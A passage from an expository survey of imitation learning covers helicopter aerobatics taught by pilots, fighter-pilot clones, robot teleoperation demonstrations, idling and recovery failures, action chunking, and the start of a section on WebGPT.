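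*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested the assumption behind Zhang and colleagues' theorem on 12 simulated manipulation tasks. At many points in a run, Goyal added a small error to one action, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and measured whether the deviation grew or shrank. Most measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, the deviation grew more often than it shrank, and clearly stable states were rare.

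The theorem allows a deviation to grow before it fades, so short-term growth alone does not contradict it. In system 1 of the earlier example, a single action error doubles within about four steps and drops below its original size only after 12. An eight-step measurement, the length Goyal used for chunks from diffusion policies, would make this stable system look unstable. Goyal found that growth usually came early and warned that short measurements exaggerate it. But most of the other measurements covered 24 steps, and clearly stable states were still rare, so the theorem's assumption looks doubtful for many of these tasks.

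Letting the clone observe and choose a new action at every step after the added error also seldom turned a growing deviation into one that clearly shrank. Goyal therefore recommends training clones on disturbed runs, so that they learn corrections that ordinary demonstrations rarely contain.

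## Helicopters and fighter aircraft taught by expert pilots

A program can calculate the corrections that demonstrations leave out if it has a model of the aircraft and a path to follow. A group at Stanford University did this with aerobatic model helicopters. They copied the manoeuvre an expert pilot was trying to fly and used an automatic controller for the stick movements. Other researchers have trained neural networks to copy control movements directly for similar manoeuvres in simulated fighters and aerobatic aeroplanes.

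### Stick movements timed by attitude

Before the Stanford work, Vladislav Gavrilets at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded a pilot repeatedly flying the same manoeuvres with a radio-controlled helicopter. *Autonomous Aerobatic Maneuvering of Miniature Helicopters* (Gavrilets, 2003) reports that the pilot's stick inputs during a roll were simple: the pilot either held a command steady or changed it at a constant rate over 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, with little sign of continuous correction. The helicopter's attitude determined when the pilot made the next change. The pilot began to centre the sideways stick when the helicopter was still about 50 degrees short of level.

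Gavrilets argued that simply replaying these commands would not produce consistent flights, because a helicopter is unstable and disturbances would make every run different. He therefore added controllers that measured how fast the helicopter was turning about each axis and adjusted the rotors to match a commanded rate. The pilot's strategy stayed the same with these controllers switched on, so Gavrilets could turn the pilot's commanded rates into a program. For a roll, the program does the following:

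- It raises the commanded roll rate to 165 degrees per second over 0.3 seconds.
- It holds that rate until the helicopter has turned through 310 degrees.
- It lowers the rate to zero over 0.2 seconds and waits another 0.2 seconds.

Waiting for a set angle is safer than waiting for a set time. If the helicopter rolls 10 per cent too slowly, a program that switches at a set time stops about 36 degrees short of level. A program that waits for 310 degrees stops about 5 degrees short, because the error builds up only over the last 50 degrees.

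In *Human-inspired control logic for automated maneuvering of miniature helicopter*, Gavrilets, Mettler and Feron call this kind of program a state machine because it moves from one mode to the next when a set condition is met. Other controllers levelled the helicopter before each manoeuvre and returned it to steady flight afterwards. The helicopter flew rolls and other aerobatics without a pilot, including the split-S, a half roll onto its back followed by half a loop downwards. In one split-S it descended 30 metres and came out within 5 degrees of the opposite heading.

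The pilot supplied the sequence of commands and the conditions for switching between them, and the added controllers supplied the stabilising feedback. During a manoeuvre, those controllers corrected the turning rates but not the position. Gavrilets warned that the helicopter's state at the end of a manoeuvre could therefore vary widely in strong wind.

### Inferring the path the pilot intended

A controller can correct its position only if it has a path to return to. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, used a pilot's flights to help find a model of the helicopter and a cost function. Their helicopter then flew flips, rolls and circling manoeuvres called funnels. But they had to specify the target paths by hand, and hand-specified paths never worked for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail at the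 ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. The helicopter's pitch, thrust and movement depend on one another in such a complicated way that it could not fly the paths they specified.

In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) obtained the path from demonstrations instead. Their pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and they kept about five of the better attempts. Each attempt had different flaws, so together they contained more information about the intended manoeuvre than any single attempt.

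Averaging the recordings moment by moment would not recover that manoeuvre, because the pilot flew it at a slightly different pace each time. If two recordings of the same up-and-down movement are a quarter of a cycle out of step, their average moves only 71 per cent as far as either. The average may also be a path that no helicopter can fly. Abbeel and colleagues instead treated each recording as a distorted copy of one hidden path:

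z(t+1) = f(z(t)) + b(t) + noise

yₖ(j) = z(τₖ(j)) + dₖ(j) + noise

Here z(t) is the intended state of the helicopter and its controls at time t, and f is a rough model of how the helicopter responds. The term b(t) corrects the errors that the model consistently makes at that point in the manoeuvre. In the second line, yₖ(j) is record j of demonstration k, and τₖ(j) is the matching time on the intended path. The term dₖ(j) is a slow drift in position that the pilot did not intend.

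The program stretches or compresses each recording in time to fit its current estimate of the path, re-estimates the path from the aligned recordings, and repeats. The researchers could also add facts about the manoeuvre, for example that a flip should stay in one place. The loops the program inferred were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, although nobody had specified that a loop should be round.

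### Calculating the corrections

The rough model came from 20 minutes of flying, in which the pilot made sudden movements with each stick. It was good enough for hovering, but during some aerobatics its predictions of vertical acceleration were off by up to 3g. The helicopter's response depends partly on the air it has stirred up, and the model had no measurement of that air.

A helicopter that repeats a manoeuvre meets similar conditions at the same point each time, so Abbeel and colleagues fitted a separate model for each moment along the path instead of modelling the air. They gave the most weight to records from within a second or two of that moment. This step also relied on the time alignment to identify which records belonged together.

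A linear-quadratic controller, the type that Suc and Bratko fitted to crane operators, then calculated the corrections. The system with a single number x, whose deviations grow by 20 per cent a step without correction, shows how this works. Let x now be the distance from the intended path, and let the cost be the sum of x² + u² over all future steps. The lowest total cost is p·x², and the best correction is u = −k·x, where

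p = 1 + 1.44·p/(1 + p)

k = 1.2·p/(1 + p)

This gives p ≈ 1.95 and k ≈ 0.79, so each step shrinks the deviation to about 41 per cent of its previous size. The correction still works with a fair amount of error in the model. If uncorrected deviations grow by 40 per cent a step instead of 20, the same correction shrinks them to about 61 per cent of their previous size.

The helicopter's controller did a similar calculation with many quantities at once. Twenty times a second, a computer on the ground used the helicopter's estimated state to work out the best commands for the next two seconds. In simulations, two seconds was usually enough to bring the helicopter about 80 per cent of the way back to the path. The controller also added up position and attitude errors over time, so that a steady wind would not keep it off course.

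### Results in the air

The group could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. It flew flips, rolls and two complete airshows, and completed the tic-toc on the first attempt. On the first flight of one airshow, its root-mean-square position error was 3.29 metres. Adding data from its own flights to the model reduced this to 1.75 metres. During rolls on the spot, its position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres under the earlier controller. That comparison does not isolate the benefit of the demonstrated path, because the new controller also had more accurate models.

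The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations, and its plotted flights were typically more consistent than his. This resembles the clean-up effect in the early flight clones. But the target path was already a cleaned-up version of the pilot's flying, so judging both by how closely they followed it favours the controller.

The flights in wind are better evidence of stabilising skill. In winds of about 20 miles per hour, the helicopter completed some manoeuvres only because it recalculated its commands in flight. During one tic-toc, the wind pushed it so far away that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back. On a calm day, it could finish an airshow using only corrections calculated before take-off, though it flew less accurately.

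The group also landed the helicopter with its engine off, a manoeuvre called autorotation. Air flowing through the rotor keeps it spinning during the descent, and the pilot uses the energy stored in the rotor to slow down just before landing. The controller first held a steady glide, with target speeds typical of the pilot's glides. At 9 metres above the ground, it began to follow the pilot's best braking manoeuvre, which the researchers had slowed down so that it ended with no forward speed. For the last half metre, it kept the helicopter level and let it sink. The controller made 25 landings without damaging the helicopter.

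For the "chaos" manoeuvre, in which the helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning about its rotor axis, the researchers needed only demonstrations of ordinary flips. They removed the spin from the path and the model, so the controller tracked the rotor's tilt regardless of where the nose pointed, and then commanded a spin of 320 degrees per second. At that rate the helicopter turns 16 degrees between commands, so the program rotated each command by half that angle to compensate. A clone of the stick movements in an ordinary flip could not have flown this manoeuvre, because the spin keeps changing which stick movement produces a given tilt.

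The controller depended on a model of its particular helicopter. According to Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*, the group's pilot, Garett Oku, could fly aerobatics with helicopters he had never seen. Abbeel and colleagues say that updating the model from new flights removes many of the errors caused by modest changes in the aircraft. They compare this to the short time a human pilot takes to get the feel of an altered helicopter.

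### A fighter clone in a changed aircraft

Researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency copied a pilot's stick movements directly. In the thesis *On the Efficiency of Transfer Learning in a Fighter Pilot Behavior Modelling Context*, Viktor Sandström trained a neural network on data from a human pilot flying a fighter in the military simulator Virtual BattleSpace 3. He then changed the simulated aircraft's dynamics so that it responded quite differently to the controls.

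*Deep learning with limited data* (Luotsinen, Kamrani and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a network flying a course of waypoints. The network received information about navigation and the aircraft's orientation. It also received how fast these were changing, because a snapshot cannot distinguish steady level flight from a fast roll passing through level. Its outputs went to a virtual joystick.

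The table compares a network that had already learned to fly the original aircraft with one that had no prior training. Both trained on increasing shares of new recordings from the changed aircraft.

| Share of new recordings used | Waypoints completed, untrained network | Waypoints completed, pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 27% | 60% |
| 50% | 27% | 60% |
| 75% | 47% | 100% |
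| All | 100% | 100% |

The 20 per cent in the first row fits the earlier calculation that a frozen copy of a pilot can fail when the aircraft's response changes. The pretrained clone adapted with fewer recordings than the untrained one, but a human still had to fly the changed aircraft to make those recordings. With 75 per cent of the recordings, the pretrained clone reached every waypoint, but on average it passed 2.2 times as far from them as the human did. With all the recordings, this ratio fell to 1.06.

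Luotsinen and colleagues caution that the distances varied a lot and that firm conclusions would need a larger sample. The completion rates are also all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests the test was small. The saving of about a quarter of the recordings is therefore a rough estimate.

### Cloning a controller that follows a pilot

*An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control* (Sever, Demir and colleagues, 2024) describes work toward a substitute for expert pilots in simulator tests of new aircraft. Such pilots are scarce, and an aircraft's design keeps changing during development. Turkish Aerospace Industries provided recordings of pilots flying a split-S and a chandelle (a climbing turn that reverses the aircraft's direction).

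From these recordings, Sever and colleagues took only the roll, pitch and yaw rates. A controller based on a model of a simulated F-16 then computed the control movements that would reproduce those rates at other speeds and altitudes. This gave 39,480 records from 56 simulated flights. The grid of speeds and altitudes they describe would give 147 flights, so it is unclear which conditions the 56 covered. A neural network learned to copy the controller's commands. The network therefore cloned an automatic controller following a human manoeuvre, and its training data did not include the pilot's stick movements.

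This makes it possible to compare a controller that follows the manoeuvre with a clone of that controller's commands. The controller reproduced the manoeuvres, but the clone drifted away from them as its errors compounded. In the split-S, the clone's mean squared errors imply that its turning rates were typically off by about 22 degrees per second.

To improve the clone, Sever and colleagues modified DAgger, which trains a clone on an expert's corrections in situations the clone reaches. In their version, Confidence-DAgger, the clone flies until its turning rates stray too far from the pilot's, and then the controller takes over. After two rounds, the clone's typical error in the split-S fell to about 6 degrees per second. In the chandelle, the error rose from 7 to 8 degrees per second after one round and then fell to 4.

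Unlike ordinary DAgger, Sever and colleagues' algorithm, as written, stores whichever command went to the aircraft. When the clone is in control, its own commands therefore enter the training data, including any small errors in them. The guarantee for ordinary DAgger does not automatically apply to this version.

The researchers then adapted the clone to an aircraft designed by Turkish Aerospace Industries. They froze about 90 per cent of the network's parameters and retrained the rest on a single demonstration with 669 records. The typical error was about 4 degrees per second in the split-S and 9 in the chandelle. The researchers call this exceptional generalisation, but tested the clone at the same speed and altitude as the demonstration. One example can therefore be enough to adapt a familiar manoeuvre to a new aircraft, but the test does not show whether the clone can fly that manoeuvre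 under other conditions.

When Sever and colleagues made the aircraft heavier, the clone started both manoeuvres smoothly but could not finish them. They left the clone unchanged and trained a second network by reinforcement learning to correct it:

command = clone's command + 0.1 × learned correction

The second network earned a higher reward the longer it kept the turning rates close to the pilot's, and a large error ended the flight. After one to two hours of training, the combined system completed both manoeuvres without any new pilot data. Sever and colleagues do not state how much weight they added, so it is hard to judge how robust either system is. The training needed no new demonstrations only because the researchers could already simulate the heavier aircraft's dynamics.

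### Learning from amateurs and judging students

Rui Camacho, who had cloned his own flying of a simulated F-16, later helped to clone the flying of amateurs. In *Performing Aerobatic Maneuver with Imitation Learning*, Freitas, Camacho and Silva (2023) asked 25 amateur volunteers to fly three manoeuvres in Microsoft Flight Simulator X. They collected between 153 and 162 examples of each manoeuvre and scored them on qualities such as the roundness of the loop and how well the aircraft stayed in a vertical plane. They then trained clones on all the examples or only on the best 90, 75 or 60 per cent.

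Leaving out the worst examples generally helped, and some clones flew better than most of the people they had learned from. Four of the best split-S clone's five flights would have ranked in the top quarter of the human examples. Combining examples from different pilots had been a problem for the early Cessna clones, but it mattered less here, probably because the manoeuvres left pilots little choice. The volunteers flew at full throttle, and the clones controlled only the elevator and ailerons.

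Training a clone only on the best flights could also narrow the conditions in which it worked. The half Cuban eight is most of a loop followed by a half roll on the way down. The clone trained on the best 60 per cent of flights scored highest on this manoeuvre, but it did not start until the aircraft reached nearly 200 knots, even though 140 was enough to complete the loop.

Each test began in similar conditions, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the clones recover from disturbances. The clones' inputs included pitch, bank and speed, but not heading or position. If a gust turned the aircraft away from its original heading, the clone could not measure the error. Abbeel and colleagues' controller could return to the path because it compared the helicopter's position with the path throughout the flight.

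A clone may also face unfamiliar situations when someone else is flying. In *Augmenting Flight Training with AI to Efficiently Train Pilots*, Guevarra, Das and colleagues trained a clone on 12.5 minutes of straight and level flight by experts in clear weather. While a student flies, the clone compares its own pitch and roll commands with the student's and displays a warning when they differ too much. A student's large mistakes lead to situations that recordings of good pilots rarely contain, so the clone's advice may be least reliable when the student most needs it.

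### Copying the path or the controls

The evidence favours learning the path over copying the pilot's stick movements when the aim is to fly a known manoeuvre reliably. Abbeel and colleagues' helicopter flew outdoors in strong wind, while the stick-copying clones flew in simulators and had trouble with changes in the aircraft. However, none of these studies compared the two approaches with the same pilot and aircraft. The helicopter also relied on much more engineering, including a ground computer, cameras to track its position and controllers designed for each kind of task.

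Sever and colleagues' comparison is closer, because the controller and its clone flew the same manoeuvres in the same simulated F-16. The controller did better than the clone, but it used an accurate model of the simulated aircraft. Real aircraft are harder to model, as the errors in the helicopter's rough model showed. Abbeel and colleagues solved this with models that were accurate only near a particular flight path, so each new manoeuvre needed more data.

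A path also has to describe what the pilot is trying to do. This is easy for a loop, but even the engine-off landing needed a steady glide before the path and a different goal after it. Abbeel and colleagues suggest that a planner could combine learned manoeuvres into longer missions. In air combat, the planner would also have to respond to an opponent, and a recorded path does not show how the pilot would have reacted if the opponent had turned the other way.

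Copying the path also discards much of the pilot's way of correcting errors. This helps if the pilot overcorrects or reacts late, but it is a drawback when the aim is to find out whether a human could control a new aircraft, because a controller with faster reactions might have no trouble with an aircraft that would oscillate under a human pilot.

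## Robots taught by human teleoperators

A robot arm's built-in controller usually makes the fastest corrections, so a program that copies the commands of a teleoperator, a person who steers the robot remotely, learns more about the path the arm should follow than about the control movements needed to follow it. Clones of teleoperators tend to fail less dramatically than clones of pilots. For example, the arm may never start moving, reach for a point between two sensible ones, or miss an object and not try again.

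The equipment can be simple. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), the operator moves a small "leader" arm by hand and a second arm copies it. A computer records the second arm's joint positions, the commands and the images from two cameras thirty times a second. The clone receives the images and joint positions and outputs a target for each of the six joints. Other groups let the operator steer with virtual-reality controllers or a smartphone.

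### What the operator sees and feels

The operator often knows more about the scene than the clone will. For the recordings in *Train Offline, Test Online* (2023), operators worked in the same room as the robot and could look at the objects directly, while a clone has only the camera images. But *MoMaGen* (2025) reports that operators struggle to judge depth in a simulated scene, so they hesitate with the gripper almost still before they touch anything.

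A demonstrator may also rely on touch, or on small corrections that the robot cannot make. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) points out that two sets of recordings can contain only successes and still produce clones that succeed at different rates. The clone also responds later than the operator, because its computing time adds to the operator's reaction delay, as it would for a clone of McRuer and Krendel's pilot.

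Some movements are easy for the robot but awkward for the person steering it, such as turning a wrist joint through several full revolutions. In *Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues (2025) let operators trigger a ready-made unscrewing routine and recorded the trigger as part of the demonstration. A clone that learned when to use the routine succeeded in 67 per cent of trials, compared with 38 per cent for an ordinary clone.

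People can also record demonstrations without a robot, which is faster but makes the recordings less like what the robot will experience. *FOMI* (2026) compared the two methods by fine-tuning π0.5, a policy pretrained on data from many robots. With 25 demonstrations per task, the success rate was 70.5 per cent for teleoperation and 42.0 per cent for robot-free recording. Robot-free recording was about twice as fast, but teleoperation still gave better results for the same recording time. At the reported speeds, half an hour yields about 25 teleoperated demonstrations or slightly more than 50 robot-free ones, and 50 robot-free demonstrations gave a success rate of 59.1 per cent.

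### Pauses that never end

Operators pause before they begin and again before difficult movements. Cowling tested the effect of the opening pause, typically 2.8 seconds, on the green-ball task. Cowling trained Diffusion Policy on 12 to 200 of the original demonstrations, and then on copies with the pause removed. The table combines the results for all amounts of data and includes three other policies trained on the original demonstrations. One of these, ACT, was trained from scratch.

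| Policy | How far ahead it predicts (seconds) | Trials in which the arm never started |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, uncut recordings | 1.6 | 106 of 110 |
| Diffusion Policy, wait removed | 1.6 | 15 of 150 |
| SmolVLA, uncut recordings | 1.7 | 94 of 200 |
| π0.5, uncut recordings | 1.7 | 0 of 310 |
| ACT, uncut recordings | 3.3 | 0 of 300 |

With the wait removed, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 49 of 150 trials. It did best with 50 demonstrations, succeeding in 25 of 50 trials. Cowling tested the two versions on different days, but a change in the equipment is unlikely to explain the difference, because a new clone of the uncut recordings, tested alongside the others, still failed to start in 9 of 10 trials.

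Cowling suggests that the length of the prediction matters. Diffusion Policy predicts 1.6 seconds ahead, and the wait at the start of a recording is longer than that, so its training target there is just to stay still. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, so its target usually includes the first movement. But π0.5 predicts no further ahead than SmolVLA and never froze, so prediction length cannot be the whole explanation.

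The human pause does not fully account for the freezing either. Diffusion Policy carried out 24 actions, or 0.8 seconds of movement, before processing a new image. In a typical wait of 84 frames, the next 24 actions are all idle for the first 60 frames, or about 71 per cent of the wait. A clone that could not tell these frames apart and chose at random between waiting and moving in the recorded proportions would have started moving within ten seconds in about 98 per cent of trials. Cowling's arms stayed still for 30 seconds. Training had apparently produced a single response to the opening image, which turned a short pause into a permanent one. Similarly, *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* reports that trained policies often keep only one option per situation. The dim light during testing also contributed, since Diffusion Policy started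 in 16 of 50 trials in bright light and 2 of 50 in dim light.

Pauses in the middle of a task are harder to cut out safely. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) trained clones on nine simulated two-armed tasks, using 214 to 616 human demonstrations per task. In 84.9 per cent of the failed runs, the arms at some point stopped making progress and barely moved. The clones' actions varied about six times less in these states than elsewhere, which means they were repeating one ineffective action rather than switching between options.

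Filtering small movements out of the training data and executing 40 actions at a time instead of 20 cut the share of failures that included idling to 3.5 per cent. But this often lowered the overall success rate, perhaps because people also make small movements when a task requires precision. Chen and colleagues got better results by leaving the data unchanged and nudging an idle arm back towards its starting position. This raised success by an average of 4.4 percentage points in simulation, and by 15 to 35 points when a real robot hand plugged in a connector, though each of those figures comes from only 20 trials. An arm can also freeze without having learned to do so from a person. The policy for the real hand had learned from a program that never paused, yet 90 per cent of its failures without nudging included idling.

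Many groups delete pauses from demonstrations by a fixed rule. *SCAP* (2026) removes every step in which no joint turns by more than 0.0001 radians and the gripper opens or closes by less than 0.1 mm. The rule has no minimum duration, so it would also remove a deliberate wait for an object to settle. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) speeds up the demonstrations instead. Policies trained on 100 of these demonstrations per task worked faster, and on some tasks they also succeeded more often.

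### Two good grasps and a bad average

One operator may pick up a cup by the handle and another by the rim. A clone trained on squared error would average the two, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the result can be an invalid grasp. Predicting several actions at once does not help, because the clone averages whole sequences. A clone trained on absolute error is partly protected because its best prediction is the median. If 60 per cent of otherwise similar demonstrations use the handle, the median is a handle grasp, while the average lies between handle and rim.

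Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, tested this on a surgical robot that had to grasp tissue, using demonstrations of two ways to do it. A clone that predicted a single action averaged the two and never succeeded. Another clone could represent both ways but had settled on one during training, and it still succeeded in 85 per cent of trials.

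Policies that keep every strategy can still fail. In four simulated navigation tasks, Datres and colleagues trained policies that turn random numbers into routes around obstacles. If one random input produces a route to the left of an obstacle and another produces a route to the right, the inputs between them produce routes in between, unless the output changes abruptly. On the two tasks with 16 possible routes, the policies reproduced nearly all the routes but succeeded only 37 to 52 per cent of the time. The clone that predicted a single route failed on all four tasks.

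How much this matters depends on how often people act differently in the same situation. Datres and colleagues estimated that five common simulated benchmarks contain between 1.0 and about 1.2 distinct options per situation, compared with 2.3 for the tissue recordings over a similar length of time. Predicting a single action remained competitive on those benchmarks, consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that flow policies had little advantage on most tasks.

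Older results therefore need careful interpretation. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) shows a clone that can push a block from the left or the right and commits to one side in each run, which is good evidence that it can represent both. *Physical AI* also cites an insertion task with a tolerance of one millimetre. A method that scores candidate actions succeeded 83.3 per cent of the time, compared with 6.7 per cent for squared-error regression. The precision required may explain that gap as much as any variety in the demonstrations does.

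### Demonstrations without mistakes

Like the good pilots who taught the Cessna clones, skilled teleoperators provide few examples of recovery. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 1 per cent sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. Only 3.68 per cent of the recordings contained a recovery, in which the operator returns to an earlier, familiar situation. Corrections, in which the operator finishes the current step from wherever the arm has ended up, appeared in 16.58 per cent. Quality control can make the shortage worse. *Visible Touch* (2026) found that reviewing recordings afterwards favoured shorter runs that offered less chance of recovery, so it dropped success as a condition for keeping a recording.

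The RaC method deliberately collects examples of recovery. A clone trained on ordinary demonstrations attempts the task while an operator watches. When failure seems close, the operator takes over, moves the arm back to a familiar position, completes the step and ends the run. Backing away from a half-inserted hanger undoes some progress, so these actions, unlike the expert's labels in DAgger, are not always the best way to finish the step.

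A simple calculation shows why backing away can still pay. Let q be the chance that an attempt at one step succeeds, and r the chance that the robot recovers from a failed attempt and can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of eventually completing the step is

q / (1 − r·(1 − q))

If a robot succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time (q = 0.8) and never recovers from a failure, it completes five steps in a row 33 per cent of the time. If it recovers from 90 per cent of its failures and can try again, this rises to 88 per cent, even though its first attempts are no better. Recovering is often easier to learn than the step itself, because the robot can try again from many positions, while the shirt is properly on the hanger in only a few.

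On a real five-step task of hanging a shirt, Hu and colleagues reached 78.3 per cent success with five hours of data. They compare this with 75 per cent in earlier work by another group, which used 5,345 demonstrations, or about 89 hours if each took one minute, as Hu and colleagues assume. With 60 trials, the uncertainty in the 78.3 per cent figure runs from roughly 66 to 87 per cent, so the two success rates are indistinguishable, although Hu and colleagues used much less data. The two groups also used different robots and policies.

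Their comparison on a single robot is fairer and shows a smaller gain. With the same amount of human data, RaC was at least twice as efficient as ordinary demonstrations at hanging shirts. It also beat HG-DAgger, which does not require going back first. The clones still did not learn from equal amounts of data, because RaC also trained on runs that the robot completed unaided, which did not count as human data.

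Experiments on a simulated assembly task help explain the advantage over HG-DAgger. When operators intervened without the rule, they recorded three to ten times as much correction as recovery. Ending the run after each intervention also helped. Hu and colleagues suggest that if the run continued, its later steps would begin from situations that the human and the clone had created together and that the clone would not reach alone.

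### Learning from corrections and practice

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence observe in *π\*0.6* (2025) that taking over from a moving robot to correct it is disruptive, and that even experts do not intervene consistently. Interventions can fix large mistakes but are a poor way to teach subtler qualities such as speed. Their method, RECAP, therefore also trains the robot on its own attempts, including failures.

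A separate network learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is finished, with a large penalty for failure. The change in this estimate shows whether the robot's actions helped. Suppose the estimate is 100 steps. If it falls to 70 after the next 20 steps, the robot is 10 steps ahead of the forecast. If the robot drops something during those 20 steps and the estimate rises to 130 instead, it is 50 steps behind. RECAP labels each action as good or bad by comparing this gain or loss with a threshold for the task, and labels all human corrections as good. The policy learns to predict the recorded actions with the label as an extra input. When the policy controls the robot, this input is always set to "good."

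Practice and corrections more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding varied laundry. For assembling cardboard boxes, Amin and colleagues ran two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections, and successes per hour doubled. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they ran two rounds, each with 300 unaided attempts and no corrections, and successes per hour rose by about half. In a stricter test, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up from two rounds of 600 unaided attempts, and it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

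The starting policy in these comparisons had learned the task from demonstrations alone, without the additional data. The improvements therefore reflect both more data and a different kind of data, and they don't show how much the same number of hours of new demonstrations would have helped. Amin and colleagues did compare RECAP with two other reinforcement learning methods on identical data, for T-shirts and shorts. Both other methods were much slower at producing folded clothes, so the way the robot learned from its attempts clearly mattered.

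### Acting in chunks while the computer thinks

The robot policies in Cowling's study, RaC and π*0.6 all predict actions in chunks. This can limit the growth of errors and help a clone cope with a demonstrator's pauses, but the robot does not respond to anything new while it carries out a chunk. If something moves just after the camera image, the robot's response has to wait for

time to carry out the chunk + time to compute the next one

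Cowling's ACT carried out 100 actions at a time, so it could go 3.3 seconds without responding to new observations. For π0.5 the figure was about 1.8 seconds, including 0.17 seconds of computing. Hu and colleagues' policy predicted one second of movement but carried out only the first half before predicting again. When trained on 100 demonstrations, ACT still succeeded in 37 of 40 trials, more than any other policy in Cowling's study. But the ball lay still until the gripper reached it, so a late reaction would seldom have caused a failure, and the result is weak evidence about tasks in which objects move.

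Longer chunks do not always help. When Chen and colleagues doubled the number of actions between observations to prevent idling, success often fell, but they had also filtered the training data, which may have contributed to the drop. Zeng and colleagues' table-leg experiment is clearer evidence because they varied the chunk length by itself. They found that the best length depended on the demonstrator.

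Computing time causes a separate problem. In Cowling's set-up the arm stopped at the end of each chunk while the computer worked out the next, so π0.5 lost about a tenth of its control steps. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) introduced real-time chunking, which computes the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one. The method uses recent delays to forecast how long the computation will take, fixes the actions the arm will carry out in that time, and makes the new chunk continue from them.

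The robot never has to stop, but it still acts on old information. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that if a new chunk takes d steps to compute, the robot takes its next d actions from the previous chunk. The number of these actions grows with larger models and faster control. A computation of 170 milliseconds spans about six steps at 30 commands per second and nine at 50.

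*Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) measured about 170 milliseconds for one pass through its model, and the delay varied by no more than one step on the same hardware. For its main experiments, it held the delay at eight steps, or 267 milliseconds, by adding idle time whenever the model finished early. Fixing the delay makes the comparison between methods fair but does not test sudden changes in delay. The 267-millisecond delay is nearly twice that of McRuer and Krendel's pilot on the aircraft whose stick set a rate of turn. A robot arm that holds its commanded position can tolerate such a delay far better than an unstable aircraft can.

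*Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) distinguishes having an action ready at every step from reacting quickly, and notes that having an action ready guarantees a faster run but not a successful one. A small test by Cowling illustrates this. Three badly trained copies of π0.5 succeeded once in 30 trials with real-time chunking, and never when the arm stopped to compute.

### Failures the operators did not cause

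Those copies of π0.5 performed badly because of how Cowling fine-tuned them. One training recipe adjusted 0.07 per cent of the model's weights, and the resulting clones succeeded in 4 of 110 trials. Another recipe, using demonstrations from the same set, adjusted 16.7 per cent, and its clones succeeded in 130 of 200. The first recipe's clones may have learned too slowly, since raising the learning rate tenfold took one of them from 0 to 5 successes in ten trials.

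The better clones struggled instead to carry the ball. With 25 or more demonstrations, they reached it in at least 37 of every 40 trials but carried it in only 28 to 31. The gripper probably wasn't the cause, because ACT used the same one and, with 100 demonstrations, delivered nearly every ball it carried. Cowling suggests that π0.5 may have trained for too few steps, or that the part of the model left unchanged during training limited its control of the grip.

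Human demonstrations do contribute to several of the other failures. A clone may be unable to recover because nobody showed it how. It averages strategies only when the demonstrations contain more than one and the training method blends them. A human pause becomes permanent only if the clone learns from training to stay paused, and a clone can also idle when no human paused. Computing delay comes from the model and the hardware.

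### How much of the training is still imitation

Measured by recorded time, almost all of the robot training for Physical Intelligence's policy came from human demonstrations. The policy began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, together with images and text from the web. Two rounds of practice at box assembly then added 1,920 attempts. If each had lasted the full ten minutes allowed, they would have totalled 320 hours, less than 2 per cent of a 20,000-hour collection. Even RECAP's reinforcement learning consists largely of predicting recorded actions, with labels marking which ones the policy should prefer.

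These figures date from November 2025 and describe one company's policy, so they don't establish the share for every leading system in late 2026. Research from October and November 2026 still starts from demonstrations. *FOMI* fine-tunes π0.5 on 25 to 100 demonstrations per task, and *SCAP* uses 50 for each of two instructions. Cowling's results show that pretraining on other robots' data can help when demonstrations are scarce. With 12 demonstrations, the pretrained π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 40 trials and ACT in 1 of 40, but with 100 demonstrations π0.5 no longer had an advantage.

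Researchers are also trying to improve the teachers. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* taught novices how to move the robot's hand, at what angle to make contact and how fast to go. The novices later recorded demonstrations without guidance. Robots trained on these demonstrations succeeded more often than robots trained on the same number of demonstrations from untrained people. The novices kept the skill for two months.

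## Software agents trained on human demonstrations

Like a robot arm, a program that uses a web browser or plays a computer game can learn from recordings of people. Its actions are clicks, key presses and typed commands. A half-completed form doesn't change while the program works out its next action, so a small mistake doesn't grow by itself, unlike the lean of a balanced stick. Even so, clones of computer users have failed at tasks that their demonstrators found easy. Studies from 2021 and 2022 measured how well programs performed with cloning alone, and how much they improved when they also learned which of their own attempts had worked.

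### Answering questions with a browser

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a browser. At each step the model received a written summary that included the question and the current page, and it produced a command, such as to run a search, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage or go back. It learned the commands from about 6,000 recordings of people answering questions with the same browser. The model had no memory of earlier steps beyond what the summary contained.

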